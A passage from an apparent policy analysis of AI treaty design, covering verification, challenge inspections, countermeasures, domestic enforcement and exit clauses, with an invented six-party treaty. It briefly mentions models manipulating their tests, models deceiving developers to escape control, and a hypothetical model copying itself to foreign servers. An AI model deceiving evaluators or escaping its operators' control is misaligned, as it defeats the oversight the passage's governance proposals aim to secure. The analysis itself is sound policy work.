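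The time the parties have depends on how many chips the violator has hidden. The table combines the training speed Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chip with their views on how easily intelligence services could find a secret data centre.

| Hidden chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 28 hours |
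| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly low | 4 months |

A large site could pass the limit before anyone had time to respond, so the parties would have to find it while the violator was still building it. A small site would take weeks or months to pass the limit, but the parties might never find it.

### Establishing that a breach took place

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, a party that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation. The accused party must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser is still not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a *challenge inspection* of the site where it suspects a violation. Once the Council calls for one, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

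Suppose state B questions state A at noon on a Monday. A must acknowledge the request by midnight on Tuesday and explain itself by noon on Saturday. If the Council acts at once, the inspectors enter by noon on Sunday. B could save time by requesting an inspection directly under Article X, but the Council has no deadline for deciding.

Twenty-four hours is fast for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. But a day is enough time to hide a model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send elsewhere in under half an hour. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site, but that would not stop a transfer by cable. The inspectors would probably still find the chips, so they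 could prove that A had an undeclared data centre, though perhaps not what it had trained there.

The voting rule is a more serious weakness. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States and China would both have to approve a challenge inspection, and presumably also any finding that a party has violated the agreement. Nothing in the draft excludes the accused state from the vote, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification programmes, with access to all the technical body's information. The United States could then reach its own conclusion about a Chinese site, but other governments might not trust it because it came from China's main rival.

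The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspections, has the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The United States and China both accepted this in 1997. MIRI's two-member Council could not copy the rule, because if one member accused the other, nobody would be left to vote. To adopt it, the Council would need perhaps a dozen more members, and the two powers would have to accept that smaller states could send inspectors into their data centres.

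Even the better rule, the one for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has hardly tested great powers' good faith. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the U.S. law that implements the convention lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security.

### Why courts rarely decide such disputes

An international court can rule on a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction by treaty, special agreement or general declaration. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. China has no general declaration in force. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause on jurisdiction, and either country could refuse to join a treaty that had one. A judgment may also go unenforced. After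 the Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

A missing state can prevent a ruling even between two states that have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on seabed oil. The Court declined to decide because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction. The same could happen under an AI agreement if one party sued another for running a model that a non-party's spies had stolen from the first party. The judges could not hold the second party responsible without first ruling on the non-party's theft.

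Where a court does have jurisdiction, it can rule on incomplete evidence. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state alone controls the territory. It concluded that Albania, which kept a close watch on the strait, must have known about the minefield. A court could similarly infer a hidden training run from chip purchases and electricity use. But the judges also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for evidence without permission. A state that hacked a foreign data centre to prove a breach might face the same criticism.

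Drafters can define breaches that are simple to prove. If the treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a site within 24 hours and the host keeps them out, the refusal is itself a breach, and nobody has to show what the chips were used for.

### Responding with countermeasures

Suppose states A, B and C agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and to exchange safety test results, and A then hides a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the law of *state responsibility*, a state that breaches an international obligation must end the breach and make reparation. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and courts treat many of them as customary law.

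If a private company carried out the run, its conduct does not automatically count as A's. A is responsible if its officials directed the company, or if A broke its own duty to prevent such runs. MIRI's draft obliges parties not to "permit" them, so a government could claim that it did not know about the run. That excuse would be weaker if the treaty also required every party to license large data centres and check how their owners used them.

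B can respond with a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that the law allows because A broke the rules first. For example, B could stop sending its test results to A, but would have to keep sending them to C. B must first call on A to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before then. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Its purpose must be to make A comply, so B has to resume the exchange once A does. B may not use or threaten force, or violate fundamental human rights.

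A proportionate response can differ in kind from the act that prompted it. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from moving passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on their way to Paris. The United States prepared to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators held that this was not clearly disproportionate.

B could not justify its own training run above the cap as a countermeasure, because the run would also break B's promise to C, which had done nothing wrong, and B could not undo it. B would have to rely instead on the separate rules on material breach.

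A countermeasure is risky without an authoritative finding of breach. If A never exceeded the cap, B is itself in breach for withholding the results. Governments therefore often prefer *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as cancelling a visit or refusing visas. If the exchange of test results was only a political commitment, B can withhold them as retorsion.

It is also unclear what A would have to do to comply once the run was over. Reparation should restore the earlier situation where possible, which would mean deleting the model. But B could hardly verify that A had kept no copy. The treaty could instead specify what happens to an unlawful model, for example by requiring A to hand it over for testing and keep it only on computers under inspection. The treaty should also forbid parties to suspend incident alerts as a countermeasure. If a model escaped in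 B and B did not warn A, the damage could spread to C as well.

If a key state is not bound, a violator may be able to get from it what the parties withhold. For example, if the United States were not a party, the parties could cut a violator off from their chips, but American companies could still supply it unless US export law prevented them.

### Warning signs, audits and the problem of access

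A dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone establishes a breach. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore suggests agreeing in advance on earlier warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in computing power. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the better strategy.

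This requires less of the two governments than a permanent cap, since they need to agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants. But computing power is the only one of these warning signs that outsiders can observe with any confidence. The others appear in a company's internal records and test results. Independent evaluators inside the companies could see them, but Wagman points out that this leaves the problem between rival states unsolved. Her agreement could work without trust, but foreign evaluators would still need access to the companies. A government that kept them out could deny that any warning sign had appeared.

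Wagman's idea of making cheating costly comes from finance. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF's standards are not a treaty, but experts assess how well each country applies them, and the FATF publishes a list of countries with serious failings. Foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Her *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) proposes similar expert panels for AI. Companies and states that met the criteria would gain market access and cooperation, while others would face rising costs.

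The FATF's record supports Wagman's argument in the case of countries that need foreign banks. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and tightened its laws to get off it. In 2016, however, assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, and the FATF did not list it. An AI version could probably put pressure on a mid-sized country in the same way, but the United States and China would be harder to influence. Wagman calls an understanding between the two essential, though she thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could turn it into lasting pressure.

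Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on audits by national AI safety institutes. The institutes would test models above a compute threshold during development, with access to the models' internal workings. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to ensure that its developer paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and its parties would need to include the United States and China.

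The American and British institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. A government could then avoid a pause without visibly breaching the treaty, because the duty to pause arises only if an institute finds the risk unacceptable. Current tests are inconclusive enough to allow this. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that shows a dangerous capability in a test is not necessarily dangerous in practice. A second party's institute should be able to repeat any disputed test at the developer's site.

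If the United States did not join, an American developer could refuse a foreign institute this access. The institute could then test only what ordinary users can reach, which excludes any model the company has not released.

### How domestic law reaches the companies

Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement, including any pause, to the states. Each party would need laws that let it stop a developer, and officials able to use them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that talks between Washington and Beijing need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without such agencies, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

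Some governments already have rules for companies that do not depend on any treaty.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Companies that put such models on the EU market, wherever they are based | For the most powerful models, testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
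| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety plan that the developer must follow; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A public safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
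| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Nothing legally binding | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. These powers apply even if the United States and China have ratified nothing, because the company accepts EU law by selling in the EU.

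The EU's power over a company depends on how much the company wants to sell there. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, and continued to develop it elsewhere. The Act excludes military systems and largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally for research. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen without the host country's permission. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024, French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total for breaking data protection rules. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. A foreign developer that offered its model as a free download could take the same position.

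Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join EU members in admitting to their markets only models that have undergone testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A company would find it harder to give up all these markets than one. But the plan would not cover a model that its developer never sold.

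American state laws cover some of what the EU cannot, because many leading developers are based in California. California's SB 53 requires the largest ones to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, but it does not cap training or let officials stop a release. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, or if the model deceived its developer to escape control in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but other countries have no right to see them. Congress could override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

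The US federal government may have more influence over AI developers than statutes give it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, claims that it has established a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models. If he is right, a president could enforce parts of an AI agreement informally, but the next president could drop the arrangement in the same way, and foreign governments would have no say in it.

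The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies' willingness to comply. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI, and called it "morally binding". A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government analyses the one-page text in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire). The signers say that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and use the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

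The accord could still gain some force through other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer would take a legal risk by falsely advertising an independent audit, though not by failing to do something it merely believed it should do. California's SB 53 offers a better route because it requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. If a company wrote the accord's audits into its plan and then skipped them, the state could fine it up to $1 million per violation, although that is a small sum for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

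## Keeping cooperation going after a lapse or an exit: a worked case

Several governments' institutes for testing advanced AI models already cooperate without a treaty. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India did not join. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) names the United States as the network's first chair and lists three areas of work: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems.

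The members began with shared tests. For the launch, American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. An encyclopedia entry, *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, describes a July 2025 exercise on evaluating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The exercise covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

The network later narrowed its purpose to the science of measurement. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

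The network was still active in July 2026, when AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members. They had just met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. They plan to cover agents next. This work would help an AI treaty, because parties can compare test results only if they measure the same things in similar ways. But the work gives no member a right to another member's results or to any company's model.

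### What happened when governments changed

American and British ministers signed a memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024. The institutes planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and to explore staff exchanges. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Both countries changed government within ten months of the signing, and both institutes survived under new names. In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and ended its focus on bias and free speech. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the center also renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to fit the new administration's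 directives. In September 2025, the two governments signed a wider technology memorandum. The memorandum is evidently a political commitment, because in the text published in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the "Participants intend" to use their expertise in evaluations.

A year later the British institute nearly lost the access to new models that it depends on most. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before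 release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, and that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Britain lobbied Washington successfully, but it had no treaty right to invoke. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed to recognise this when asked how durable the outcome was. He said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

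The American institute still operates, now as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It wrote voluntary guidance with two security agencies on AI agents that escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the center had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign institute that wants the center's test results may therefore need the White House to agree.

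Britain has meanwhile strengthened its ties with other countries. Its institute signed a memorandum with Australia's in May 2026. On 13 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that the British and Canadian institutes would share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. These partners can share expertise but cannot replace access to American models.

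### An invented treaty with six parties

This case is invented. The United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea conclude a five-year treaty that enters into force on 1 January 2028. Each party must report serious AI incidents to the others within 72 hours and share the results of its safety tests. A secretariat in Seoul, with staff on loan from all six, runs the exchange on $30 million a year. The United States pays $12 million, China $8 million and the other four $10 million between them. Decisions need four votes, including those of China and the United States. Any party may leave on four months' notice.

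A new American president takes office in January 2029. On 1 September 2029 (month 20), the United States gives notice that it will leave the treaty. It leaves on 1 January 2030 (month 24), and the treaty's term ends on 1 January 2033 (month 60). If China left instead, only the sums of money would differ.

Suppose first that the treaty contains nothing beyond these rules.

| Bare text | Day of notice (month 20) | Exit (month 24) | End of term (month 60) |
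|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Binds all six | Ends for the United States | Ends for everyone |
| Confidentiality of data already shared | Binds all six | Open to dispute between the United States and the others | Open to dispute among all |
| Staff access | Continues | Americans lose access to the secretariat, and the others to the American institute | Ends |
| Funding | The United States still owes its share | $12 million a year is missing | Ends |
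| Voting rules | The United States keeps its veto | Perhaps no decision can pass | Perhaps no extension can pass |
| Duties of the other five | Unchanged, including towards the United States | Continue among the five | End |

Even the duty to report, the simplest row, is unclear when a model escapes shortly before the exit. If a model escapes in California at noon on 30 December 2029, the 72 hours for reporting it run out at noon on 2 January, a day and a half after the exit. The United States could say it no longer has to perform the treaty. The other parties could reply that they were entitled to the report from the moment the model escaped.

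Confidentiality raises a similar question with higher stakes. By month 24 the American and Chinese governments each hold two years of test results on the other country's models, which probably describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. A departing state keeps obligations that arose while it was a party, but lawyers could disagree about whether the duty to keep test results secret is one of them or ended when the state left.

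The voting rule could do more damage than the missing money. Until month 24, the United States can veto the secretariat's budget for 2030, which it will not help to fund. After that, the treaty still requires its vote, even though it is no longer a party. A sensible reading would drop the requirement, since the parties can hardly have meant to paralyse themselves, but any government that wanted the paralysis could insist on the literal text. The five could amend the rule by unanimous agreement and apply the amendment provisionally while their parliaments considered it, but each could demand something in return for its consent. If they fail to agree, the treaty expires at month 60, even though all five may want to keep it.

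### The same exit with repairs

The drafters could have added these clauses before anyone signed:

> (a) A party must keep shared information confidential after it leaves and after this treaty ends, except to warn of an imminent danger to life. It must also report any incident that began while it was bound.
>
> (b) From the day a party gives notice, the others may withhold new test results from it. It has no vote on its exit, on budgets for later years or on extending this treaty.
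>
> (c) Decisions need two thirds of the parties entitled to vote, including China and the United States. Neither country's agreement is required on the matters in (b) once either gives notice, or on any matter once either leaves.
>
> (d) After five years, this treaty continues for one year at a time unless the parties decide, at least six months in advance, to end it.
>
> (e) A former party may rejoin on thirty days' notice. It must first pay what it owes and report serious incidents that occurred in its absence.

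Japan and South Korea, two of the six, have already tested two of these ideas. Their 2016 agreement on sharing military intelligence renews automatically every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice to end it, and it protects information already exchanged even if the agreement ends. South Korea gave notice in August 2019, during a trade dispute. It suspended the notice that November, hours before the agreement would have ended, and formally withdrew it only in March 2023.

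A lasting duty of secrecy is a burden, because each party must guard a rival's data indefinitely and punish officials who leak it. Without the exception in (a), the duty could stop Japan from warning hospitals about a flaw it learned of from an American test. But the exception weakens the duty, since each government decides for itself what counts as imminent.

Automatic extension would have prevented the 108-day lapse of the US–China science agreement in 2024. Its drawback is that a state that agreed to a five-year trial must act to get out. That seems minor when the state can leave on four months' notice, though some legislatures will dislike a commitment with no final date.

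The voting repair is the hardest to negotiate. The EU offers a partial precedent. After Britain gave notice in March 2017, EU law excluded it from the other members' decisions about its departure, but it kept its vote on most other business until it left. Clause (c) goes further by removing China's veto along with the American one, because China would otherwise be the only state able to block everything. Any four of the remaining five states can then decide. China would have to accept in advance that an American decision could end its veto, and the United States would have to accept the same about a Chinese decision. Either might refuse to join on those terms.

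The secretariat also needs a reserve to pay salaries after the exit. If each of the six parties paid 20% more in 2028 and 2029, they would raise an extra $6 million a year. The resulting $12 million would replace the American contribution for one year. The agreement should rule out refunds of this money. From 2031, the remaining five parties would have to raise their contributions by two thirds or run a smaller secretariat. Suing for unpaid dues is not a realistic alternative. The United States left about $260 million in dues unpaid when it withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

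The six testing institutes could sign a parallel memorandum outside the treaty at the same time. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a possible model, covering information on frontier capabilities, research findings and staff exchanges. When the Japanese–Korean intelligence agreement seemed about to end, South Korean officials pointed to a 2014 arrangement between the two defence ministries and the Pentagon as a substitute. It was a poorer one because it covered only North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes and routed information through Washington.

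A memorandum can continue after month 24 because it doesn't depend on the treaty. But a government can stop the exchange with a request to its own companies or officials, as Britain discovered in September 2026. The memorandum also makes leaving the treaty more attractive, because a state that expects to keep receiving useful alerts loses less by giving up its duties. China is in a worse position than Britain because it is outside the existing network and would have to build a working relationship between agencies from the beginning.

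An easy route back has the same drawback. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2018, rejoined in July 2023 and announced two years later that it would leave again. Clause (e) calls for a returning state to submit its missing incident reports, so that its absence leaves no permanent gap in the record. But if there are many reports, or they are embarrassing, the state may prefer to stay out.

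With all of these repairs in place, the same American exit has different results.

| With repairs | Day of notice (month 20) | Exit (month 24) | End of first term (month 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Binds all six | Still covers American incidents that began before the exit; later alerts are voluntary | Continues among the five |
| Confidentiality of data already shared | Binds all six | Binds all six | Binds all six |
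| Staff access | Continues, except to test results withheld under (b) | Possible only under the memorandum | Unchanged |
| Funding | The United States still owes its share | The reserve fills the gap for one year | The five pay for everything |
| Voting rules | No American vote on the exit, later budgets or extension | Four of the five decide, with no vetoes | The treaty continues without a vote |
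| Duties of the other five | Incident reports unchanged; new test results may be withheld from the United States | Continue among the five | Continue |

Suppose that in March 2031 a model escapes from an American laboratory and copies itself to servers in South Korea. The treaty is still working, so South Korea can warn the other four parties within hours of noticing. But the United States has no duty to tell South Korea anything. The American institute may send an alert under the memorandum if the White House allows it. The drafters could lawfully have extended the reporting duty for two years beyond any exit, but this would have the same effect as a longer notice period, and states would resist it for the same reasons.

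No clause can replace the cooperation of American engineers, who know what the model can do and how it got out. The five remaining parties also can't check whether the United States still protects the test results it took when it left. If China concludes that it is now sharing its weaknesses with four American allies and getting no American data in return, it can leave the treaty four months later.

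### What an exit would do to MIRI's council

MIRI's draft treaty has the same voting problem in a more severe form, because its Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Article III doesn't suspend a member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal. For the next twelve months, a departing power could block the budget, any inspection of its own sites and any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the treaty from day to day. The body's director-general can lower a training limit alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A power that was leaving in order to train larger models could therefore make the lower limit lapse by voting against it.

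Article III also has no rule on what happens to the seat after the exit. It makes the Council an organ of the coalition, which consists of the parties, so a former party presumably loses its seat. The remaining member could then make the Council's decisions alone. If the United States left, China could appoint the director-general, order inspections in every other party and raise the limit of twenty inspections a year for each country. It could also amend the treaty, because under Article XIV amendments take effect when the Council agrees, without ratification by the other parties. If China left, the United States would have the same powers. Japan or Britain, having agreed to joint control by two rivals, would then be under the control of only one. Either could leave too, but only after twelve months and after giving up its large clusters of AI chips.

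If the seat instead belonged permanently to the two countries named, the Council could not make any decision without the state that had left, including adopting a budget or replacing the director-general at the end of a four-year term. Money would be a problem on either reading, because only Council members pay for the regular budget and a sole remaining member would have to cover all of it.

Several other articles name the United States and China instead of referring to Council members. Article IX suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Article IV requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Read literally, this would prevent a South Korean university from starting such a run after an American exit unless the United States sent an inspector. Article X entitles both countries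 to all the information the technical body receives. A court would probably not let a former party keep these privileges, but the drafters could settle the matter by replacing the two names with "members of the Council".

Scher and colleagues could answer that the agreement has failed anyway once either power leaves, since they consider no agreement viable without both. That is probably right about the cap on training. But somebody would still have to run the inspections during the notice year and look after the chips already under supervision. A Council with five more members from the start could do this, provided a departing member lost its vote on its own exit. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly as AI advances. With seven members, it would need majority voting to stay quick, and the United States and China would lose their vetoes.
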